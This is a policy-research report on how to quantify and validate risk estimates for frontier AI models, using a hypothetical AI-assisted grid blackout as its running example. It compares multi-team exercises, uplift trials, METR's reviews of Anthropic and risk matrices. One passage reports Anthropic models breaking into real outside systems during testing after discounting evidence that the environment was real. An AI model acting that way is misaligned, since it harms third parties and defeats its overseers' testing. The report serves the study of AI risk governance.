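The AI Office, which already pays for risk models, could organise an exercise on the grid attack. Twelve teams would be reasonable, with four using each of three methods: the scenario method, a Bayesian network and a broad estimate that doesn't divide the attack into steps. Comparing the first two methods with the broad estimate would show whether their extra detail makes teams agree more or less. Teams could come from providers, evaluators, universities and security companies, but not from the company that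 developed the AI model. For each method, at most one team should include people who invented it.

The organisers would have every team assess the same version of the AI model, with the same tools, safeguards and permitted users. They would give every team the same test results, attack records and description of a fictional grid operator, and share the answers to any team's questions with all the teams. They would also need to define the harm exactly, for example as the expected number of times in the year after release that criminals using the AI model cut power to at least 100,000 households for at least six hours.

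The exercise would have three rounds, with more fixed in each:

| Round | What the organisers fix | What the teams decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI model, grid operator, evidence and definition of harm | Pathways and all estimates |
| 2 | Also a combined list of everyone's pathways | All estimates |
| 3 | Also the number of attempts and the success rates without AI | How much the AI model helps |

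If the spread of estimates shrinks most between the first and second rounds, the teams disagreed mainly about the pathways. If it shrinks most between the second and third, they disagreed mainly about the world without the AI model, and better tests of AI models would not have helped much. The organisers should keep the estimates secret until the end, so that teams don't adjust their answers towards one another's.

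To measure the spread, the organisers could take the base-10 logarithm of each estimate and divide the variance into a part between methods and a part between teams that share a method:

σ² = σ²(methods) + σ²(teams)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 between methods and 0.5 between teams. The total standard deviation is √(0.09 + 0.25) = 0.58, and 95% of estimates should lie within a factor of about 14 of the median. This factor can serve as a minimum value for *k*, the possible error in a single team's estimate. With an estimate of 0.03 attacks a year and a limit of 0.1, a provider could not call the risk acceptable, because 14 × 0.03 is 0.42. To do so, it would need an estimate below about 0.007. The true *k* could be larger, since an error that all the teams share doesn't add to the spread.

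Twelve teams would give only a rough value, though that is still far more than anyone knows now. If the logarithms of the estimates behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, a measured factor of 14 would be compatible with a true factor anywhere from about 6 to 90.

The organisers should also record how many pathways the teams' lists have in common, whether the teams rank the safeguards in the same order, and how many reach the same verdict. They should check how often one team's stated range contains the other teams' best estimates. If it rarely does, the ranges are too narrow. Finally, they should compare the teams' reasons, because the US study showed that matching numbers can be misleading. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* includes among its lessons the need to compare qualitative as well as quantitative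 results.

Companies may refuse to take part if a bad result could embarrass them, but the organisers could identify each team's results only by a number, as the ASSURANCE report does. The detailed analyses would also have to stay private, as they did in ASSURANCE, because a good list of pathways could help an attacker. Speed is a harder problem, because ASSURANCE took three years and an AI model would be long out of date by then. An exercise limited to one risk might take a few months, and the organisers could repeat it with a newer AI model to see whether the teams' results were closer.

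## Whether the result is right, and whether it carries over to other AI models

Several teams could agree that criminals will black out the region 0.03 times a year and all be wrong. The only direct test is to compare the figure with what happens. This is difficult because large-scale harms are rare and a provider may replace the AI model before enough evidence comes in.

### What accident-free years prove

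Forty accident-free years are only weak evidence that a plant is very safe rather than a thousand times more dangerous. Suppose an engineer thinks a plant is equally likely to average one accident per million years or one per thousand years. Forty years without an accident should raise her confidence in the safer figure from 50% to only 51%. An accident would be much stronger evidence. It is about a thousand times as likely at the more dangerous plant, so her confidence in the safer figure should fall to about 0.1%.

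If accidents happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of having none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). This drops to 5% when λ*T* is about 3, so *T* accident-free years rule out only rates above 3/*T* with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of one accident per million reactor-years takes 3 million accident-free reactor-years, which 400 reactors would need 7,500 years to accumulate. The grid estimate would take less time to check, but showing that the rate is below the limit of 0.1 a year would still take 30 years without a blackout, and no provider will offer the same AI model for that long.

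Rae and colleagues describe an experiment that would show whether risk estimates are accurate. Engineers would carry out the same project many times in parallel, run each plant for 30 years and compare the accidents with the estimates. Nobody can do this with real plants. When Rae and colleagues searched the literature, they found very little direct evidence for or against the accuracy of the estimates. One critic had claimed that fault trees underestimate risk, often by many orders of magnitude, but Rae and colleagues traced the claim to a hypothetical remark by another author.

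### The three usual checks

Instead of that experiment, engineers compare an analysis with operating experience from similar installations or with a parallel analysis by another team, or they ask technical experts to review it.

Operating experience with AI is available for common harms such as phishing, but there is hardly any for blackouts. A parallel analysis can expose a mistake, as the multi-team exercises did, but it can't detect one that both teams make. Peer reviewers can spot a wrong gate or a missing pathway. They are worse at judging numbers, because a figure that is three times too high can still look reasonable.

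Goerlandt and colleagues' 2017 review considered how often these checks catch a serious mistake. It examined the evidence that risk analysis is valid for its stated purposes and that validation methods work, but there was little research to draw on. So when a provider says that experts reviewed its analysis, an official has no good basis for deciding how much confidence that should add.

Rae and colleagues call the review of risk assessments a "black art" and tried to make it more systematic. They collected the flaws described in the literature and in peer reviews of real assessments, and sorted them into levels. An assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws in the levels below. A list like this helps reviewers be consistent, but an analysis with no known flaws can still give the wrong number.

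### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For some events, it gave frequencies as low as 9 in 10 million per reactor per year. Rae and colleagues observe that stating such a figure implies that the method can measure risk that precisely.

In 1978, a review group appointed by the NRC and led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the study's method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not say whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

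Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk when designers were more concerned with large pipe breaks. The report was therefore a good guide to which risks to examine, whether or not its estimate of the total risk was accurate.

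The later record doesn't settle whether that total was right. US reactors of the kind the study covered have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time is about 18%, so the record is compatible with the estimate. Worldwide, there had been three major core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 14,500 reactor-years by 2011. At the study's rate, the expected number is 0.7, and the chance of three or more is only about 4%. But Chernobyl had a very different design from the two American reactors the study analysed, so whether the worldwide record fits the estimate depends on which reactors are included. Fukushima is a fairer basis for criticism, because a tsunami caused it and the study had estimated that floods and earthquakes added little risk.

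The Space Shuttle flew and failed often enough to give a clearer answer. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, reported that NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Two of the programme's 135 flights ended with the shuttle breaking up, Challenger on the 25th and Columbia on the 113th. The table compares three estimates with this record.

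| Risk per flight | Chance that the first 24 flights all succeed | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | Over 99.99% |

The full record refutes the managers' figure and fits the engineers' figure well. But the 24 successful flights before Challenger were too few to distinguish between the two.

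Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used what they had learned from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at earlier dates. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. The risk hardly fell before Challenger, because nobody had dealt with the main causes, and most of the reduction came after the two accidents. If these estimates are right, even the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights by a factor of ten. But the 1 in 10 figure may be too high, because at that level of risk NASA would have been quite lucky to complete 24 flights.

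### Testing one link at a time

Analysts who can't check the total risk from an AI model can still check parts of the pathway. In the grid example, the early steps happen much more often than the harm:

| Event | Expected number in five years |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 |
| Break-ins to the office network | 15 |
| Attackers reach the control computers | 3 |
| Attackers work out the commands | 1.5 |
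| Blackouts | 0.15 |

If the risk model were right, grid operators would usually record between 8 and 23 break-ins in five years. If they recorded 40, the model would be wrong about either the number of attempts or the first step. Engineers call such events *precursors*. They are least informative about the last step, which is the most uncertain, because attackers would reach it only once or twice in five years. Operators can also count only the intrusions they detect, and the ones they miss are more dangerous.

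Testing only one step leaves most of the overall uncertainty. If the errors are independent and as large as assumed earlier, the true rate could differ from the estimate by a factor of about 7. Measuring one of the four steps to within about 20% would reduce that factor to 5.5, and measuring three steps that precisely would reduce it to 2.8. Testing steps individually does not show that they are the right steps or that the list of pathways is complete.

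The best single-link test of AI's contribution is an uplift trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI model. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation Active Site, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Only about nine people across both groups finished, so the result is compatible with AI making success nearly three times as likely or several times less likely. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

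When success is rare, a trial needs many participants to be reliable. Researchers would need more than 850 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. They would need about 325 for a rise from 30% to 45%, as in the first step of the grid attack. Running a trial of that size for every step and every new AI model is hardly realistic.

Trials are worth the trouble because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. An analyst who had relied on interviews would have wrongly concluded that AI sped them up.

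METR had trouble repeating the trial as AI models improved. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the new data became unreliable because developers held back work they expected AI to speed up, since they might have had to do it without AI. This left the tasks on which AI helped least. Criminals won't take part in trials, so researchers use students or hobbyists, whose uplift may be larger or smaller than a skilled ransomware group's.

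A *backtest* checks a risk model against past events. Analysts build the model using only the evidence available at some date, use it to predict the following year, and compare the prediction with what happened. This could work for ransomware, where there are many attacks to count. Backtests are less suitable for risk models that use language models as simulated experts, since the outcomes may be in the language model's training data. Success at predicting common attacks also doesn't show that the method works for catastrophes, which may happen in quite different ways.

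### Forecasts that could be checked

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the risk of human-caused epidemics. The median specialist put the annual risk of one with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on the AI models and on the companies that synthesise DNA, it fell to 0.4%.

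Nobody can check these probabilities, but the researchers could check the specialists' forecasts of when AI would reach the specified ability. Most of the specialists expected this after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested current AI models, they found that one from April 2025 had probably reached it already. By the specialists' own reasoning, the relevant risk was therefore 1.5% rather than 0.3%, a fivefold difference that came entirely from misjudging when AI would reach the ability.

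This is evidence against relying on expert forecasts of what AI will be able to do, at least without testing. It is weaker evidence about their judgment of how capability would translate into attacks, which they might have overestimated or underestimated. A sensible precaution is to ask experts to estimate the risk if AI had a given capability, as this study did, and to test for that capability instead of forecasting it.

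Forecasts of AI's effect on AI research have also been too low. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's staff had not expected a substantial one. Their later investigation of Anthropic produced a best guess of about 2 times.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

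The investigation concerned a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic reaches it when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its internal AI development. Faster progress increases risk because it leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next.

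METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It also found that the report's argument neglected the possibility that AI would speed up research without fully automating it, which is another pathway to harm.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below the threshold of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. An error of less than 2% would therefore reverse a conclusion based on that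 indicator, and no method of measuring research progress is close to that accurate.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the AI models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

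In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a composite benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each AI model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty varies, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The choice of assumption therefore mattered more than the measurement error.

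METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up in October to AI's help with research. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal AI model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right given the developer trial. Even if the answers were accurate, a researcher who sets up experiments much faster may still have to wait for them to run.

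Outsiders can't check much of this. METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and conducted some 15 interviews, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a real concern, but the redactions leave readers with METR's judgment instead of an argument they can examine. METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

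The published evidence would also have looked different without unreleased AI models. Zvi points out that someone who looks only at public releases can still argue that Anthropic's rate of progress has not changed, apart from one jump. That argument no longer works when unreleased models are included.

A lighter review had less access but was more open. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, so the reviewers could not check the report's claims against the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, so readers could see all of the reviewers' reasoning. An official with legal powers to request information could in principle read, in confidence, an unredacted review by people who had access to the records.

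### When a result carries over

An analysis that was right about one AI model may be wrong about the next. WASH-1400 had the same problem on a smaller scale, since it studied two reactors and applied the results to about a hundred. But engineers could see differences between those reactors in the drawings, and differences between AI models are harder to see.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with earlier AI models as one reason to think its current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. This is a reasonable starting point, because companies train successive models in similar ways. But Anthropic also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, experience with smaller AI models is weak evidence about larger ones. Methods can also fail to transfer. Jackson and colleagues note that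 the established frameworks for measuring cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable abilities and cannot represent AI capabilities that change quickly.

The Code lets providers carry findings over from one assessment or AI model to another. Under Measure 1.2, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they need not repeat parts of an AI model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Appendix 2 also lets a provider compare an AI model with another, called the *safe reference model*. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full risk process with an acceptable result. The provider must also know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

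A new AI model counts as *similarly safe or safer* for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- the provider foresees no materially different scenario for harm
- its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error
- the provider knows of no difference, for example in architecture, propensities, tools or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk

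The provider may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk. If an AI model qualifies, the provider doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators or publish a summary of its Model Report. The rule saves effort where little has changed, and a provider releasing a smaller, cheaper version of an existing AI model should be able to use it. But the rule can fail in several ways.

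Benchmarks can stop distinguishing between AI models when scores approach the maximum. If the reference model solves 96 of 100 hacking puzzles and the new model solves 97, the difference is within the margin of error. The new model might be able to run a month-long attack that the reference model could not, but a test made of short puzzles would not show it. The Code requires benchmarks to be state of the art, which helps only if a harder test exists.

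Two AI models with the same capability scores could also differ in propensity, for example if one is more inclined to deceive its users. The third condition covers this only if the provider knows about the difference, so a provider that tests less is less likely to find a reason for a full assessment.

The circumstances may have changed even if the AI models are identical. Suppose the reference model passed when criminals tried to attack the grid 10 times a year, and they now try 40 times. The same step probabilities give 0.12 successful attacks a year, above the limit of 0.1. The provider would miss this if it compared the two AI models without rechecking the assumptions behind the original verdict.

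Small differences could also add up. If each AI model could serve as the reference for the next, ten increases of two percentage points would total twenty percentage points. Requiring a reference to have completed the full process limits such chains, but the Code is unclear on whether a process with some parts reduced under Appendix 2 would count. Providers could avoid the problem by always comparing with the last AI model that had a complete assessment.

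Any error in the reference model's assessment, such as an overlooked pathway, also carries over to every AI model that relies on the comparison. Under the Code, a reference model can lose its status, but the provider then has six months to find another or carry out the full process, and AI capabilities can change a great deal in that time.

### How quickly test results expire

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures their hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. On 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest range without human help in every run they completed. This range was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. The earlier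 GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

A claim made in April that AI models could take over only weakly defended networks would have been out of date within eight months. In the grid example, this would affect the second step, from the office network to the control computers. The range had no active defenders, though, and the testers had switched off the AI models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show how often criminals would succeed against a real operator.

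The tests behind existing risk models have also become dated. In October 2025, when Murray and colleagues set their lower level of AI capability, the leading AI models solved about 55% of Cybench. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 solved practically all of it when allowed 30 attempts at each puzzle. The two figures aren't directly comparable because of the repeated attempts, but Cybench can no longer distinguish between the strongest AI models. The best score on BountyBench was 12.5%, which left more room to measure improvement.

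Once a test is saturated, a risk model that converts its scores into probabilities can no longer reflect progress. If experts gave the second step of the grid attack a probability of 0.4 for an AI model that can solve the hardest task, every later AI model also gets 0.4, however much better it is. Analysts then need a harder test and a new round of expert judgments, which removes much of the method's practical advantage. The problem extends beyond hacking. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic kept its rating for risk from automated research at "low" but with less conviction, and its best task-based tests in that area had saturated.

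Providers could state with each result what would make it expire, such as a new AI model scoring above 90% on the test or completing a range that no model had completed before. An expiry date alone would be a poor guide, since a result may stay valid for a year in one field and a few weeks in another.

### When the setting is not what the testers think

A test result can also mislead if the test environment isn't set up as the testers believe. The UK institute disclosed in its cyber-range report that a setup error had given the AI models extra starting access. This makes the attack look easier than it would have been without that access. The institute still judged that the results supported OpenAI's highest rating for cyber risk.

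In a more serious case, Anthropic's AI models broke into real outside systems in four incidents during testing. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

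An AI model that breaks into a real system it wrongly believes is simulated may behave differently when it knows the system is real, so analysts can't simply infer its propensity to attack real targets from such a test. The test itself also became a pathway to harm. Because the incidents happened during testing, a risk model that starts with the AI model's release would leave that pathway out.

Assumptions about safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the account on ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier, and Anthropic revised its risk rating for past months as a result. In the grid example, safeguards reduced successful attacks with AI from 0.152 to 0.079 a year. If those safeguards had stopped working unnoticed, the provider would have kept reporting a rate below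 the limit of 0.1 while the real rate was about 50% above it.

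## Choosing one method over another

The international standard IEC 31010, first published with ISO in 2009 and revised in 2019, is the general guide to choosing a risk assessment technique. It describes dozens of techniques, including fault trees, HAZOP and Bayesian networks. The factors to consider include the purpose of the assessment, the importance of the decision, the time, data and expertise available, the complexity of the situation and any legal requirements. Under the 2009 edition, a suitable technique should also fit the situation, help people understand the risk and how to treat it, and be traceable, repeatable and verifiable.

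These factors rule out some choices. A provider with three weeks before a release can't run an expert panel that takes a month. But the factors can conflict, and the standard doesn't rank them. For a rare catastrophe, the importance of the decision favours a detailed analysis while the lack of data favours a simple one.

Ziosi and colleagues draw on IEC 31010 for techniques but prioritize a safety guide's definition of risk. ISO 31000, the general standard that IEC 31010 supports, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so even a delayed product launch counts as a risk. A provider can use techniques from IEC 31010 but should use the AI Act's definition of harm.

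### Flaws that undermine an analysis

Rae and colleagues call their graded list of flaws a *maturity model*. It lists 78 flaws at four levels, plus an ideal level that no analysis can reach. A single flaw holds an analysis at that flaw's level.

| Level | Condition of the analysis | Examples of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | Reviewers can't reconstruct what the analysts did | No stated system boundary; no description of the method |
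| 2. Invalid | Errors in the analysis far outweigh the uncertainty about the risk itself | Human error left out; a result that exactly meets the target |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | Errors are about as large as the uncertainty about the risk | Dependent events treated as independent; no rival risk model considered |
| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent people can still disagree, because the science is unsettled | Disputed weight given to a data source; a suspected pathway that nobody can confirm or rule out |
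| Ω. Ideal | No criticism or new finding could undermine it | None |

If a provider reports 0.03 successful attacks on the grid a year without defining "attack", its analysis is at Level 1. If the definition includes attacks by employees but the analysis has no pathway for them, the analysis is at Level 2. Explicitly excluding those attacks would remove that flaw but could introduce another Level 2 flaw, a scope so narrow that the analysis answers the wrong question.

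Rae and colleagues found an estimate that a mechanical containment system would fail only once in every 10^72 times it was needed. The analysts had assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, and a one-in-a-million chance of failure for each bolt would give that figure. If only 1% of the bolts' failures had a cause shared by all twelve, the system's chance of failure would be about one in 10^8.

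Rae and colleagues tested the list against nine published peer reviews and found all but two of the flaws in at least one review. This was a weaker test of whether the list was complete, because they added a flaw whenever a source mentioned a new one. They ordered the levels using their own judgment. Reviewers may also disagree about which level an analysis belongs to. In a peer review of a risk assessment of gluten in food, one reviewer found mainly Level 1 flaws and another mainly Level 4 flaws.

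The maturity model is for grading finished analyses, but it also helps in choosing a method. An analysis that uses a simple method, documented and applied correctly, will reach a higher level than one that uses an elaborate method nobody can reconstruct. Rae and colleagues add that an analysis needs a higher level as more people use it for more purposes. An official comparing reports from several providers can't work around their flaws the way an engineer can work around the flaws she knows about in her own fault tree.

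### Three tests for the state of the art

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a memo from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative and the think tank The Future Society, argue that providers can't decide among themselves what counts as "state of the art" under the Code. Because the standard must go beyond the practice that providers already accept, it needs support from independent experts, academics and civil society. The memo proposes three tests:

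- *availability*: providers can feasibly adopt the measure now
- *proportionality*: the measure strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden, with more burden justified where risks are high or uncertain
- *verifiability*: outsiders can check the claims made for the measure

Under the proposed process, someone would monitor current practice for gaps, anyone could submit evidence for a better measure, and the AI Office would then decide whether the measure qualifies and announce the result. The Future Society also recommends a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

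Two of the tests are fairly easy to apply to the scenario method. It is available, since its developers have published and applied it, and largely verifiable, because critics can recalculate the results with other figures. Proportionality is much harder to assess, because nobody has measured how effective the method is, and the benefits of quantified risk analysis remain unproven even in older industries. The memo recommends that the AI Office issue guidance on how to evaluate effectiveness. For risk analysis, the obvious evidence would be multi-team exercises and backtests, without which judgments of proportionality are a matter of opinion.

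In the Code's recitals, Samwald and colleagues allow a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. A provider whose AI model can't solve even elementary hacking puzzles may not need a Bayesian network to assess the risk of attacks on power grids. But this standard is hard to meet, because a model may fail a test only because the testers used weak tools.

### Labels, matrices and ranges

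A one-word score is the quickest of the Code's example formats to produce but the hardest to compare across providers. A risk matrix at least separates probability from severity. Only a range of probabilities with a range of damage can be compared directly with a numerical limit.

Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique of matrices, showed that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose that a probability of at least 10% a year counts as high, as does damage of at least €100 million. A risk that is high on both scales is red, and a risk that is high on only one is yellow.

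| Risk | Probability a year | Damage | Rating | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional blackout | 9% (low) | €900 million (high) | Yellow | €81 million |
| Wave of ransomware | 11% (high) | €110 million (high) | Red | €12.1 million |

A provider that dealt with the red risk first would be putting it ahead of a risk almost seven times as large. Cox also showed that a matrix can rank risks worse than random choice when severe events tend to be rare. This is a serious objection because large disasters are usually rarer than small ones.

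Better design limits these errors. If every band is a factor of ten wide and the rating rises by one with each band on either scale, two risks with the same rating can still differ by a factor of almost 100. When ratings differ by one, the lower-rated risk can be almost ten times as large as the higher-rated one. When they differ by two or more, the higher-rated risk is always larger, provided the analysts put each risk in the correct bands.

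Ranges avoid the usual objection to replacing matrices with numbers, which is that exact figures make guesses look like measurements. The objection does hold for a single figure such as "€81 million" when nobody knows the probability to within a factor of five. If the blackout has a probability of 1% to 50% a year and would cost €300 million to €3 billion, the expected damage is between €3 million and €1.5 billion a year. If the ransomware has a probability of 5% to 20% a year and would cost €50 million to €200 million, the expected damage is between €2.5 million and €40 million a year. The ranges overlap, so the evidence doesn't establish which risk is larger, although the blackout could be far worse. The matrix ranks them anyway, which also implies more precision than the evidence supports.

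A risk matrix is acceptable for a first sorting of many risks if all providers use the same numerical bands. A matrix used for a release decision should come with the ranges.

### Where safety cases fit

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim breaks down into smaller claims until each rests on evidence a reviewer can check. For the grid, the main claim could be that criminals using the AI model will cause no more than 0.1 blackouts a year. Supporting claims might be that the list of pathways is adequate, that the probability estimated for each step is sound and that the safeguards work.

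A safety case doesn't produce probabilities or aim to cover every risk, so Jackson and colleagues regard it as a complement to risk modelling. The risk model supplies evidence, and the safety case connects it to the decision. A safety case can also expose unstated assumptions in a calculation. For example, the formula for successful attacks has no term for whether a misuse filter was running all year. A reviewer of the safety case could ask for the filter's logs, which might reveal a gap like the eleven-month one at Anthropic.

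The main danger with a safety case is that its writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, not long after a safety case for the type was completed. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A provider could guard against this by having a separate team make the strongest case it can that the AI model is unsafe.

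### Matching the method to the decision

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop expected the field to need several risk models, because a model designed for one question can distort the answer to another.

To check whether risk is below a limit, a provider needs an upper bound and a procedure that others can repeat. It should fix the procedure before it sees the result, or it could keep adjusting the assumptions until the AI model passes. A rule to use pessimistic inputs is not specific enough, because pessimism compounds. Setting all four steps of the grid attack to the top of their 90% ranges gives about 0.5 successful attacks a year, roughly five times the 95th percentile of the simulated results. The higher figure may be reasonable if the experts share the same errors, but the provider has to decide that in advance.

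Assumptions can also look pessimistic without being so. The drifting gas cloud was left out of the analysis of the liquefied gas plant because of the assumption that the gas would ignite immediately, which sounded like the worst case.

To rank safeguards, a provider needs the right causal structure more than an accurate estimate of total risk. Suppose AI raises the expected number of successful attacks to 0.152 a year, and a provider is considering two safeguards. Banning suspicious accounts would keep the model from the groups behind six of the ten attempts. Filtering commands for grid equipment would remove the model's help with step 3 only.

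| Safeguards | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.152 |
| Filter only | 0.101 |
| Account bans only | 0.079 |
| Both, if they fail independently | 0.059 |
| Both, if groups that evade the bans also evade the filter | 0.079 |

In the last row, the filter adds nothing to the bans. An analyst who treated the two as independent would recommend paying for both.

Exploration, the search for risks that nobody has yet considered, needs a method that covers a wide range of possible risks. Probabilities matter little at this stage, and asking for them too early may push a team towards pathways that already have data. The aspects in the PRA for AI framework and the unsafe control actions in STPA suit exploration better than either of the leading quantitative methods.

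Of those two, the scenario method is better for comparing defences against a known attack, because it shows the steps at which each defence acts. A Bayesian network is better when one cause affects several safeguards. In the example above, adding a node for the criminals' ability to evade the provider's monitoring, with arrows to both safeguards, would prevent the mistake.

The choice is closer when the goal is to check a limit. Jackson and colleagues designed their network so that crossing a stated probability could trigger a pause or an audit, and the network is the easier method to update. But they also report that limits agreed in advance will probably require simpler and more repeatable risk models, and teams could disagree about hundreds of table entries in a large network. A small network seems reasonable for tracking whether risk is approaching a limit. Neither method provides an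 upper bound by itself, because both leave out unknown pathways.

### The methods against the five properties

In the table, "shown" means that a calculation, experiment or comparison supports the entry. "Argued" means that it rests on reasoning alone.

| Method | Coverage | Sensitivity | Reproducibility | Validity | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | Depends on the list of risks it is given | Small changes matter only at the edge of a band (shown) | Poor when teams set their own bands (shown) | Can rank risks wrongly (shown) | Same bands can serve any AI model (argued) |
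| Classical PRA | Misses some hazards (shown) | Easy to test (shown) | Often poor, better with common rules (shown) | Totals for rare accidents unproven | Poor fit for general-purpose AI (argued) |
| STPA | Good for software and control problems (mixed results) | No numbers to vary | Unknown | Gives no probabilities to check | Suits a provider's own controls (argued) |
| PRA for AI | Broad (argued) | Log records critical assumptions (argued) | Unknown | Unknown | Aspects apply to any AI system (argued) |
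| Scenario method | Limited to chosen scenarios (argued) | Main factors contribute about equally to uncertainty in cyber (shown) | Unknown across independent teams | Unknown | Works through test scores until a test saturates (argued) |
| Bayesian network | Can include wider influences (argued) | Testable, but many entries (argued) | Unknown | Unknown for AI risk | Can be updated node by node (argued) |

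The entry on classical PRA's coverage comes from two comparisons that Rae and colleagues describe. Suokas and Pyy compared hazard analyses of several chemical plants with the plants' later accidents and incidents, and found significant gaps in the analyses, especially for management and design problems. Carter and Smith found similar gaps for construction projects.

The older methods look worse in this table partly because people have tested them and found faults. Most entries for the AI methods are blank or contain arguments instead of test results, so a provider that prefers a new method because nobody has found it unreliable would be favoring it for being untested.

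### Cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control

Quantified scenarios are best suited to cyber offence, because analysts have a catalogue of attack steps, records of past attacks and tests of many of the relevant skills. A provider could first search broadly for pathways, then use quantified scenarios for the most serious ones and check the total against attack records. If several safeguards depend on the same monitoring, a small Bayesian network can replace the simple chain.

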